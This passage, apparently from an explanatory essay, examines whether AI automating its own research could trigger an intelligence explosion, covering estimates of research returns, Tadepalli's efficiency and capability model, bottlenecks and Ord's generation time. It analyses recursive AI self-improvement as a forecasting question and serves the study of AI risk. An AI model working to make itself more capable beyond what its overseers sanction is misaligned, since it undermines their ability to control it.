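times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 that is 0.87, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.8 it is 1.15, so progress slows down.

Returns, in the sense of r, can be high even as ideas get harder to find. Thorstad notes that drug research yielded over forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. In computer chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only about four doublings. That makes r roughly 5. Chip research still did not explode, because better chips didn't supply the researchers and every generation needed new factories.

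Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise to ten times today's within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks a single r misses differences in ability, because using one means assuming that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, since people remain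 the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and the same chips are spread over more and more tasks if only capability does.

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its recent growth rate by the growth rate of research staff:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The capability estimate starts from the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. After adjustments for the part due to more computing power and for how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest, the estimated returns are 3.45. The ranges are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, an explosion followed in 49 percent of cases. This figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement.

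Other estimates of r, which Tadepalli collects, disagree about which side of 1 it lies on:

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

These measurements are far from decisive, but it is much clearer how to improve them. In Tadepalli's simulation, the share of runs that produce an explosion rises from 0 percent when efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth to 85 percent when it is in its fastest fifth. One good measurement inside an AI company could therefore change a forecast much more than the discounted human record does. The main direct estimate of efficiency progress comes from a small set of openly available models over a short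 period, so it could be improved considerably.

The human record does offer some support for one of Tadepalli's assumptions, that numbers are not a substitute for ability. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he remarks that a sensible model should not imply that ten chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human. This holds however much of the difference between the species came from culture.

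### Bottlenecks and generation time

Even a precise value of r would leave the speed of takeoff uncertain. Researchers estimated r from periods when people did most of the work, and it could fall once the easier ideas run out. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must grow that fast. Chan and colleagues also lack data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

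Another gap is that the models mostly measure efficiency. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each worker no more intelligent than before. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But it means that nobody has yet modelled the explosion in intelligence that Good described. The human record has faults as evidence, but it does at least concern minds that became more capable.

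Ord also shows that the speed depends on both the returns and the generation time, his term for how long each round of improvement takes. Fermi's reactor, for example, had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes because some of its neutrons appeared only after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If rounds of improvement can never get shorter than some minimum, AI can't reach infinite capability, a mathematical singularity, at any finite date, however much it gains in each round, because only finitely many rounds fit into the time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for example if capability squared in each round, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256.

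Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. If every round of self-improvement required a new three-month run, only six would fit into the 18 months in which intelligence becomes infinite in Bostrom's model. To grow even a thousandfold in that time, AI would have to improve by a factor of about 3.2 in every round. Developers can shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach can shorten them.
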